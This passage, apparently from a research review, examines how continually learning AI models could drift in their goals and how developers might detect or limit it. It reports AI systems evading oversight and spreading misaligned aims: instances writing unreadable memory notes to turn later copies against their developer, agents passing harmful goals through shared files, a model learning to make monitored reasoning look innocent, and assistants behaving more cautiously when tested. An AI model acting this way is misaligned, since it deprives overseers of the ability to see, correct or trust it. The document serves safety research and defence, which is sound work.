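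Heredity is a practical obstacle to this route for assistants that learn in their weights, because weight changes generally can't be transferred to a successor model. An assistant handed from parent to child would lose those changes whenever the family changed models. If families or firms ever pass on AI systems in Rainey's sense, they are more likely to start with notes, instructions and code than with weights.

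## How goals might change and spread among instances: the arguments

In the example of a variant with a 5% copying advantage, some instances already had the bad habit, and the company's software copied it. The example did not explain how a model that passed its tests could come to favour something harmful, or whether an instance could pass on that preference without the company's help. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways that aims could change or spread. Learning on the job could reward aims that the developer never chose. A model could reinterpret its aims while reasoning about them and save the result. Instances could also pass aims to one another through shared memories or weight updates.

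The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization*, defines values as concepts that an agent treats as desirable in themselves, and goals as outcomes that put those values into practice. Here, both words summarise what a language model's behaviour tends to favour across many situations, and neither implies feelings.

### Training that the developer did not choose

Before release, a developer chooses the tasks a model trains on, and can remove exercises that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. A model that learns on the job trains on its customers' work instead, which by default nobody selects with alignment in mind. The post compares this to an extra stage of training whose objective is to do well at whatever job the customer assigns.

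Some jobs reward bad behavior. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who sell or negotiate often get better at manipulation. An agent that learns from billable hours or closed sales might change in the same way. In a 2026 experiment that the post cites, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Jobs that last for weeks may also lead an agent to plan for distant results.

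This route has more evidence than the other two. Composer learned to avoid risky edits, and an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. But those were habits, which may appear only where the reward taught them. A changed goal would also affect behavior in situations that training never covered. The emergent misalignment experiments come closest to showing such a change, but the researchers chose training data that was bad throughout.

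A reader objected that the post left out wireheading, in which an agent gains control of the mechanism that scores it. If the payroll assistant were rewarded based on a file of test results that it could edit, it could score well without fixing any code. One of the post's writers agreed that wireheading deserved a mention but thought it less central, because it can also happen in ordinary training and a continual learner doesn't necessarily have access to its own scoring.

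### Recasting many values as one

Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean an agent coming to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

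In Ngo's account, simplicity, which favours a single value that covers many cases, competes with what he calls conservatism, which favours keeping the values and goals the agent already has. Suppose training left the payroll assistant with three values: report failed tests, ask before deleting files, and explain every change. All three usually please the programmer, so "keep the programmer satisfied" would cover nearly every case more simply. The old and new values differ only in unusual situations, such as when a failed test would annoy the programmer and she would never find out about it unless told. The new value then favours keeping quiet, where the old ones favour telling her. Both versions would probably pass a release gate made up of ordinary sessions.

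Ngo's more alarming example of systematization is an advanced system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources, and reinterprets all three as gaining power over the world. He also gives examples of helpful systematization, and treats some of it as a necessary part of moral progress. It is difficult to predict whether the helpful or the harmful kind will happen.

A model would first have to reason about its own values, and the post lists several things that might prompt this. Being helpful can conflict with being harmless. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which describes the values the company hopes Claude will have, invites such reflection. Some situations are so new that people have no settled preferences about them. New beliefs about the world can also change what seems to matter. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity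 is nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's.

When a frozen model reasons its way to a new view of its values in one conversation, the view disappears with the context. A continual learner could save that view to its weights or memory, so its next session would begin from it.

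Ngo gives reasons to doubt that models will systematize their values very far. People feel a strong urge to systematize their morals but hardly any to systematize their taste in food, so human ethics may be a misleading guide. Large networks also have more capacity than brains, so they may have less need for simple values. A reverse process, value concretization, could make values narrower. If a model that values acquiring resources is trained only in settings where the resource is money, it may end up valuing only money. A hidden harmful aim that rarely affects behaviour might fade in the same way.

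*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the series, takes two further objections seriously. Agents may reflect only on their methods and never on their main goals, or they may reflect on their goals and find little to change because training gave them good goals to begin with.

There is little direct evidence either way. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Some values remained very stable in the text, which is mildly reassuring. But the runs changed only prompts, not weights, and stated values are a poor guide to behaviour. Claude Sonnet treated safety as a working rule but did not name it as a value in any of its nine runs. GPT-4o kept the common value words through more than 100 rounds of changes that a blind judge could not tell apart.

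*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes more direct tests of the idea. Researchers could train a model to have conflicting goals that each apply in a different context, then put it in a situation where all of them apply. They could also teach a model that explorers have discovered a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands and see whether it extends its concern for animals to the new kind.

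### Mallen's argument that some values promote their own spread

Current models influence one another partly through people. The post describes "spiral personas", chatbot personalities that have persuaded users to share prompts that recreate them elsewhere. Agents with a shared memory could spread such personalities without users' help.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, gives a reason to expect harmful values to spread especially well in such a system. In his example, a model sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a note in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances care more. The notes accumulate until the concern is strong enough to motivate an attempt to take control of the company. The argument depends on five premises,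 with varying evidence for each.

**Some instances come to have long-term, influence-seeking values that release tests did not find.** This is mostly conjecture. Mallen argues that a model could pass its audits because it rarely or never pursued hidden aims then, and that testers may be unable to reproduce the long chain of events that shapes its memory during use. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) had to use prompts to create misaligned agents, because current safety-trained models do not generally pursue misaligned goals.

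**Those values give an instance a motive to influence later instances.** This nearly follows from the values themselves, since anyone who wants a distant outcome is more likely to achieve it with more help. Das and colleagues tested whether models act on this motive, using 11 models in 20 scenarios. The first agent had a misaligned prompt but could not carry out the harmful action, for instance because it lacked a permission. A second agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, then received the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the notes led the second agent to delete a folder that held a team's only copy of its operating instructions.

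When the first agent's prompt described only what it cared about, without stating a harmful goal or telling it to pass anything on, the second agent carried out the harmful action in 18% of runs. The rate was 58% when the prompt stated the goal explicitly, and the effect disappeared when the team removed the misaligned goal. This supports the premise, but one of the prompts that described only values also described an agent that keeps notes because similar situations recur, which is nearly a hint. A value that comes from a prompt also may not work like one that a model acquires through learning.

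**Later instances can receive the values and act on them.** There is good evidence for this when the values are passed on as text. In the same experiments, goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work and passed from weaker models to more capable ones. When the team removed the memory tool, agents wrote their goals into ordinary files.

Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. Agents in separate runs left notes for one another on an improvised message board. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) interprets the incident reports as clear evidence that goals passed between runs, although no agent seems to have made a full copy of itself. One agent's mistaken idea of how its work was scored spread along with its findings. But the shared aim came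 from the task, and the agents were not trying to pass on a lasting value.

There is less evidence that goals could spread through weights. Mallen points out that reinforcement learning from people's ratings is a poor channel for this, because people decide what to reinforce. Training later versions on what earlier instances wrote would be a better channel. So a loop like Composer's would carry deliberate messages badly, while Google's proposed sleep phase might carry them well. Subliminal learning suggests that some traits could pass through text without any reader noticing them.

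The limited evidence available mostly contradicts the argument that influence-seeking values spread more than other values. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent in a six-agent coding team a prompt that combined an idea with a drive to spread it. A concern for whale welfare spread in all the models tested, while the idea that AI systems should dominate people spread in some models and failed in others. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

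However, every idea in that experiment came with a built-in drive to spread, so the experiment compares how readily agents adopt different ideas, while Mallen's argument concerns how hard carriers try to spread them. Both affect whether an idea spreads. Suppose an influence-seeking instance leaves notes for 20 others and 2% of them adopt its values. Each such instance produces 0.4 new carriers on average, so the values die out. If a harmless habit reaches only five other instances by accident but 30% of them adopt it, each carrier produces 1.5 new carriers on average, and the habit spreads.

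**Most values that spread this way are dangerous.** This is also conjecture. An agent that seeks lasting influence may well come into conflict with people who could correct it. But an agent that wants later instances to write clear documentation would also have a reason to leave them notes, and that value would be harmless. Mallen admits that the motives in his own example might be justified, though the secrecy would still be a problem.

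He called the risk speculative in that essay. In Redwood Research's later *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he describes spread during deployment as the most plausible way for current systems to become consistently hostile to their developers. He still considers it quite unlikely, because these systems are poor at planning and concealment. His real-world example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That case shows that a trait can spread through public posts, but not that it spread because Grok had a long-term aim.

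### Reasons for optimism

Character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality and set of values, could help against all three routes. According to the post, it will probably improve, and a company that retrains a model every day could include a little of it before each release. This resembles the replay methods that preserved refusals in the experiments described earlier. Nobody has yet shown that the effects of character training would last through hundreds of updates.

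Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that models with lasting memories would accumulate beliefs and behaviours, which might change their effective alignment. He has since become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, though he is still not very optimistic. His change of opinion is weak evidence, but it carries some weight because he had made the case for concern.

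Chan suggests that solving continual learning "in the right ways" would also avoid the alignment problems. Her slides draw on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. Experience acts directly on beliefs at the edge, while logic and, in Chan's version, fundamental values lie near the centre and change much less easily. If a model learned this way, a new fact about payroll software would change beliefs at the edge without affecting the model's honesty. Chan cites research suggesting that fine-tuning often adds a shallow layer around a model's existing abilities, so networks may already work a little like this.

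In the abstract of a later talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan describes one possible mechanism. If a model uses its context to work out which task it faces, training may be able to change the weights more selectively.

How well this protects values depends on the method. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation, one technique Chan mentions, preserved far fewer refusals than replaying old answers did. Even preventing all forgetting might not stop value systematization, because the assistant that now aims to keep the programmer satisfied hasn't forgotten anything. Protecting the inner beliefs would also preserve any mistakes in them, and Chan asks how developers could ensure that they are the right ones. Quine thought that no belief was entirely immune to revision.

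The post lists some benefits of continual learning itself:

- **Faster correction.** A developer that sees a model misbehave in a new situation could retrain it quickly, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. It is unclear whether a method that teaches skills well would teach alignment equally well.
- **Readable memories.** If an agent stores what it learns as text, people and monitoring software can read it. One reader added that what an agent chooses to remember may be a harder signal to fake than what it tells people. This benefit mostly disappears if the lessons go into the weights.
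- **Better self-reports.** An agent that remembers its past actions can explain them more fully, provided it is honest.

### What ten researchers thought

The series includes a small survey of AI safety researchers, *Perspectives on continual learning*. Ten people answered, and one asked to keep their answers private. The other nine included Mallen, so the survey is not independent of the arguments it covers.

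Eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early transformative agents to drift significantly as a result. The survey defined transformative AI as systems that can do the work of most full-time jobs, or work that earns over half of the world's wages. Even if the seven were a random sample of researchers in the field, their answers would be consistent with anywhere from about 10% to 82% of the field agreeing.

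Opinions also varied widely on other questions. Only three of the 18 numerical questions had all their answers on the same side of the midpoint. Everyone thought continual learning would give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training, everyone favoured more research to clarify the subject, and nobody rated the series' definition below 5 out of 10. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest probabilities were 70 percentage points apart. One respondent thought spread between instances was already relevant to current agents, and another did not see it as very distinct from the other routes.

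The organisers call the survey fairly low-effort, and they changed the series substantially after people had answered. It is useful mainly for showing that researchers who accept that models may reflect on their goals still disagree about whether this would do much harm.

### One shared lineage or many separate ones

Each route works differently depending on whether all instances share their weight updates.

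| Route | One shared lineage | Many separate lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the job | Common incentives shape everyone's model, while one customer's odd incentives count for little | Each customer's incentives shape that customer's model, so a sales firm's copy may change in ways a hospital's does not |
| Value systematization | One reinterpretation replaces the old values everywhere | Copies may settle the same conflict in different ways |
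| Spread between instances | The next update can carry a value to every instance | Weight updates carry nothing across, but shared notes and files still can |

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of producing a harmful change in goals, and tests catch 90% of those changes, which the company undoes by restoring the previous checkpoint. On average, one update in 1,000 then leaves a lasting harmful change. After 100 updates, a single shared lineage has about a 9.5% chance of having one, and if it does, every instance has it. With 1,000 separate lineages, at least one would almost certainly have a harmful change, but on average only about 95 would.

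The expected share of affected instances is the same. But a company with one lineage has to test 100 checkpoints, while a company with 1,000 lineages has to test 100,000. If the second company lacks the resources for that and shortens the tests, more harmful changes will get through. Still, most of its instances would be unaffected, which matters if the worst outcomes require many instances to go wrong together. A shared lineage is easier to monitor, but if the tests miss a harmful change, every instance has it.

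In a November 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal argue that repeated testing also makes undetectable misalignment more common over time, even if no instance tries to spread it, because developers remove the misaligned versions they detect and keep the ones they miss. In their example, the chance that the shared lineage has a harmful change reaches 63% after 1,000 updates, or about seven months at one update every five hours. This assumes that later training never removes a fault by accident, which may be too pessimistic if unused aims tend to fade, as Ngo suggests. Clymer and his co-authors propose either reducing the random changes that cause drift or improving detection faster than misalignment gets through.

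Giving instances separate weights doesn't isolate them if they still share notes or code. If a company ran 1,000 lineages with one shared memory, it would have to monitor 1,000 models, and a harmful goal could still spread to all of them. Text is also easier to copy than weights. The post generally favors storing what a model learns as text, because people can read it, but acknowledges that an agent whose lessons are all in files could copy those files and start new agents from them without stealing the weights.

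## Ways to keep a fixed point of comparison, and how far they have been tested

A developer can correct a change in a model's goals or refusals only after noticing it, which usually means comparing the running model with an earlier version. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a fixed point of comparison while a model learns, but most seem to be untested on a model that keeps updating for weeks.

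### Why test results go out of date

The safety tests behind a model card cover the version that existed at release, and Chan points out that nobody can assume the results still hold if the model keeps changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imagined coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its tests, which include refusing to write malware, but after six months of use the results no longer describe it, even though nobody has attacked it. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users push back when it refuses, and since most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons, it learns to give way more often. It may also learn to recognize formal tests and behave more cautiously during them.

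Testing again after every update would help only if the tests stayed separate from the learning. Chan warns that a model repeatedly tested on the same evaluations may overfit to them, especially when the results feed into what it learns. Suppose the company sends its assistant the same 500 harmful requests every night, and those sessions go into the training data with everyone else's. The assistant could learn to refuse those 500 requests and keep its score of 99% while refusing fewer of the harmful requests that real users make. Keeping test sessions out of the training data would prevent this. But a company that discards low-scoring checkpoints and builds on the rest still selects for whatever passes the tests, so it also needs questions that it has never used to choose a version.

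In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues consider full testing after every step infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. Cursor's tests before each redeployment suggest that it is at least possible when all users share one model lineage, provided the tests are short.

### A gate that passes every update

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the number of tests. In a hypothetical example, a released model refuses 99% of harmful requests and is updated every five hours. Each update multiplies the refusal rate by 0.999, so after t updates the rate is 99% × 0.999ᵗ. The release gate blocks an update if refusals have fallen by more than one percentage point.

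| Update | Time since release | Refusals | Fall from previous checkpoint, in points | Fall from reference checkpoint, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 98.9% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 50 hours | 98.0% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 55 hours | 97.9% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 10 days | 94.2% | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 144 | 30 days | 85.7% | 0.09 | 13.3 |

If the gate compares each checkpoint with the one before, it passes all 144 updates, because no single update lowers the refusal rate by more than a tenth of a point. After the last update, the model answers one harmful request in seven, up from one in a hundred at release. If the gate instead compares each checkpoint with the reference checkpoint, it blocks update 11, a little over two days after release.

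Replacing the reference resets the measured change to zero. If the company adopted a new reference every month, and each one's refusal rate was a point lower than the last, the rate could fall 12 points in a year without any single comparison showing the full drop.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests measuring drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating. In the example, that share could be as low as 0.1% of harmful requests at each update, even though the last version differed from the reference on at least 13% of them. *RADE* also recommends rerunning the same set of tests, which would reveal the loss if the company had kept the reference checkpoint's results.

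*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working gate for a model with 4 billion weights that trains on problems it sets itself. A new version must solve significantly more problems than the current one, and its accuracy on each earlier release's test suite may not drop by more than five points. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure. One command restores the version from which the current one was trained. Keeping every old suite is a good precaution, but the protection also depends on which score the drop is measured from. If the gate uses the previous version's score, ten releases that each lose four points would all pass, for a total loss of 40. If it uses the score from when each suite was new, the second of those releases would fail, with a total loss of eight.

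Chance makes small falls hard to measure. To detect a drop of a tenth of a point at two standard errors, the company would have to put about 80,000 harmful requests to each version. About 1,200 would be enough to detect a one-point fall from the reference. Even then, an unchanged model would fail the gate by chance about once in 200 tests, or every six weeks at this pace. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) includes among its open problems how to set reliable thresholds for systems whose answers vary. It proposes gates for companies that build on someone else's model, because a provider can update a model without announcing a new version.

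*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends first comparing an unchanged model with itself, to learn how much apparent drift is due to chance. In its experiments, most of the noise came from the model rather than from the AI judge that scored the answers, so asking more questions helped more than finding a better judge.

It also found that reasoning before answering could hide drift almost entirely. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved like a model trained on correct medical advice, even after training in which three-quarters of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a gate that tests only the default setting could pass a model that behaves badly for them.

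Stricter gates also delay useful updates. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests strict gates for systems with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

### Going back on a schedule

The company could return to the reference checkpoint at fixed intervals. This restores the tested weights exactly, and it works even if nobody has noticed a fault. In the example, returning after every ten updates would keep refusals above 98%, and returning once a week would keep them above 95%.

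Each return to the reference checkpoint discards everything useful that the model has learned since the last one. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that the best deployed agents never stop adapting, because conditions keep changing after release. The company could limit the loss by saving users' sessions and retraining the reference checkpoint on the useful ones. The retrained model would be one update away from the tested weights instead of 144. But retraining could also bring back any faults in those sessions, and even a single round of training on harmless data can remove many refusals.

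Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a "circuit-breaker" that would pause learning or roll it back when monitors could no longer predict where the model was heading, rather than on a set date. They also suggest limiting a system's accumulated experience to the amount from which the monitors can make reliable predictions.

The evidence for resetting a model to a saved version is mostly indirect. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, so a company that has kept the old version can act quickly. There seems to be no published trial of scheduled resets in a product that learns from its users, so it is hard to estimate how much those users would lose.

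### Staying within a set distance

The Oxford initiative proposes "drift bounds", under which a model that moved too far from its tested state would automatically face new tests. A model that stayed close enough could keep what it had learned. The initiative would also require companies to log what a model learned in use, so that investigators could trace a change afterwards. It is hard to decide what to measure. The distance between weights is easy to calculate, but a small edit can do great damage, as when a 9-billion-weight model rewrote itself and its accuracy fell to zero. Tests of behaviour measure what matters, but only in the situations they cover.

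Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest "contractive" update rules, which pull different versions of a model together instead of letting them spread apart. A simple rule of this kind would shrink the model's distance from the reference by a tenth before adding each new lesson:

new distance ≤ 0.9 × old distance + size of the lesson

If no lesson moves the weights by more than 0.01, the distance can never exceed 0.1. Without the shrinking, it could reach 1.44 after 144 updates. But the shrinking also makes old lessons fade. After 22 updates, or less than five days, a lesson would be a tenth of its original size unless training repeated it. Pacchiardi and colleagues present the idea as a promising direction but report no experiment on a language model.

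A more direct way to limit the updated model would be to run the reference checkpoint beside it. As the updated model writes, software would add up the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and the reference would write the rest of the answer once the total passed a limit. For example, if an ordinary token adds 0.01 and a token that depends on a new lesson adds 2, a limit of 5 would allow about two lesson-dependent tokens in a 100-token answer. This might teach the updated model to depart from the reference only where its lessons matter most. But running two models on every answer may cost too much, and the researchers who suggested the method were unsure it would work.

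### A little character training before each release

Gates and limits block bad updates, whereas a little character training before each release would push the model back towards the behaviour the company wants. In the worked example, if each round of this training closed a tenth of the gap between the current refusal rate and 99%, the rate would settle at about 98.1%, however many updates followed. If each round closed only a hundredth of the gap, the rate would settle at about 90%.

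That calculation assumes that the hundredth dose works as well as the first. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which tests character-trained models with rewards for breaking their rules, says it is unclear whether the effects of character training survive further reinforcement learning. It cites one study in which later training for skills washed out some earlier alignment training, and another in which a small share of conflicting examples erased it. Those findings are a reason to repeat the dose, but they also suggest that a few hours of users' sessions could undo it before the next one.

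Character training may also fail to carry over to the work a coding assistant does. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* examines three open models trained to show 11 different personalities. The same checkpoint showed its personality more weakly when it used tools than when it chatted. The training had reduced the models' general ability little or not at all, so it might be possible to add agent tasks to the training without much loss.

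The evidence is stronger for protective training during the update, such as replaying stored refusals or filtering examples as Bach and colleagues did, but it covers only one to four updates.

### Lessons stored as text

If a model's lessons stay in notes, its weights are still the reference checkpoint, and clearing the notes fully resets the model. Prompt optimization extends this to a kind of training, in which a second model reads examples of the first model's answers with the rewards they earned, then rewrites the first model's instructions instead of changing its weights. This performs worse than weight-based reinforcement learning, and a single set of instructions may be too short to hold every useful strategy. Steven Byrnes's doubt that notes could ever hold a whole new field of knowledge applies here too.

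A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code once it had its own notes in its context. The company would therefore have to test its frozen model together with the notes that instances had accumulated, which would differ between customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a system with such a store of notes as a continual learner for this reason, though they also recommend memory that people can read.

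### A core that does not learn

The Oxford initiative also proposes requiring models to keep "stable" parts, which hold their safety behaviour, separate from "plastic" parts, which learn in use. TTT-E2E already has a similar layout, but nobody tested whether its fixed networks protect refusals. A low-rank adapter also keeps learned changes separate, so removing it restores the original model exactly.

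While the model is learning, however, its fixed parts receive input from parts that change. Peng and colleagues therefore restricted the incoming activity as well as the weights, but some unsafe answers remained. A core that did determine the outcome would limit what the model could learn, and developers would have to be right about what to put in it.

A company could check that the mechanisms behind refusal are still there instead of freezing them. The Oxford initiative imagines researchers identifying perhaps 50 internal features that produce refusals, then examining them after every update. That would take much less work than testing thousands of prompts, and it might give warning before behaviour changed. There are no mature tools yet for tracking such features as a model learns.

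*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* offers some support for the idea that a model's internal activity can give early warning of drift. Readings of Qwen's internal activity moved steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, even when the model's reasoning kept the change from showing in its answers. The experiment covered only two small models, and the researcher induced the drift on purpose.

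### Classifiers that run during use

Chan suggests that online classifiers and metamorphic tests might still work as checks on a changing model. She notes that researchers have not yet applied either to continual learning and that these checks are probably not enough by themselves.

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers during use and flags harmful ones. Some companies could instead use probes, which read the main model's internal activity and, according to Chan, perform about as well as language-model classifiers at a fraction of the cost. A frozen classifier applies the same standard to every version of the main model.

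A fixed classifier does not stop the main model from drifting. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful answers, then in the worked example 0.05% of harmful requests would get an answer past it at release, and about 0.7% would after 30 days. Fourteen times as many harmful answers would reach users, even though the classifier would be just as accurate as before.

A monitor may also become less accurate over time. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that companies calibrate monitors on the released version, which assumes the model won't change. As the model learns, a monitor may flag things the model now handles correctly and miss new kinds of failure. Probes seem especially likely to lose accuracy, because an update can change what a pattern of internal activity means, while the words of an answer mean the same across versions.

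The company also has to keep the classifier's outputs out of the model's training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

Dropping flagged sessions from the training data would avoid that penalty, but the model could then learn to produce blocked answers, as Composer learned to make invalid tool calls when Cursor dropped examples containing them.

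### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike, so it needs no list of right answers. In Chan's example, traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but in either year a self-driving car should follow them the same way by day and by night. For the coding assistant, the company could ask for the same piece of malware in English and in French and check that the responses match. It could write new pairs for every update, which would make it harder for the model to overfit to particular questions.

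The test checks only consistency, so an assistant that comes to write the malware in both languages still passes. Metamorphic tests would therefore supplement the comparison with a reference checkpoint, for instance by revealing refusals that have weakened in only one language, but they could not replace it.

### Predicting where a model will go

Since nobody can test every version of thousands of lineages, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how systems change as they learn. Before release, evaluators would run copies of the system through long series of sessions with simulated users, some of them hostile. They would pause the learning at regular intervals, test each copy and record how its behaviour had changed. Evaluators could then use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a released copy will change, given its current state and upcoming inputs.

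Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves give reasons why the method might fail. Small differences between copies might grow quickly. If a difference doubled at every update, one of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten updates, and no monitor could measure the starting state precisely enough to predict far ahead. Learning might also have several stable end points. Even if all the copies in the trial settled into acceptable behaviour, a rare series of sessions might lead to a different end point, and an attacker could look for such a series.

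Both problems may be mild in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing this by trying the method on systems that already learn through their contexts and notes. They cite a model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context, but no comparable model for changes to its weights.

### How the law treats systems that change after release

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. An ordinary coding assistant would not usually count. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements.

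Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, any substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance are not substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the first assessment must also have covered these changes.

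The provider of a hiring tool might write that the tool will retrain every week and that its error rate for any group of applicants will stay within one point of the assessed version's. Updates inside those limits would not need a new assessment. A provider that wrote only that the tool would learn from its users would struggle to show that a 13-point loss was part of the plan. Article 43(4) does not specify which version to measure from, but the version that passed the assessment is the obvious choice.

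Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (artificialintelligenceact.eu). For example, a hiring tool that retrains on the careers of people it recommended gets no data on the good applicants it rejected. The rule would not obviously cover a model that became worse at refusing harmful requests. For such risks the Act relies more on monitoring after a system goes on sale, which its recitals describe as key to dealing with systems that continue to learn (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

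These requirements do not apply yet. The original date for high-risk systems in general was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, as 2 December 2027, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 43(4) can have little practical effect before the new dates, because a conformity assessment checks a system against the postponed requirements.

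Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* explains that high-risk systems already on the market may escape the rules unless their design changes significantly. Continual learning makes that exemption awkward, because a system could retrain every night for years and end up behaving very differently without anyone changing its design in the usual sense.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. According to Sacra's *Governance for Continual Learning Systems*, the plan must state what can change, how the company will monitor it and how it will preserve safety before an update ships.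 For software that looks for tumours in X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the detection rate on a fixed set of images stayed above a stated level. This would be a release gate measured from a reference and approved by a regulator.

Vokinger and colleagues, whom Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, want medical device rules to go further, with monitoring after approval and standardised tests while the device is learning. Such rules suit a device with a single purpose, because the manufacturer can list the acceptable changes and check each new version against known diagnoses. The provider of a general assistant would have to write its plan without knowing what users will teach the assistant or which of its many behaviours an update might disturb.
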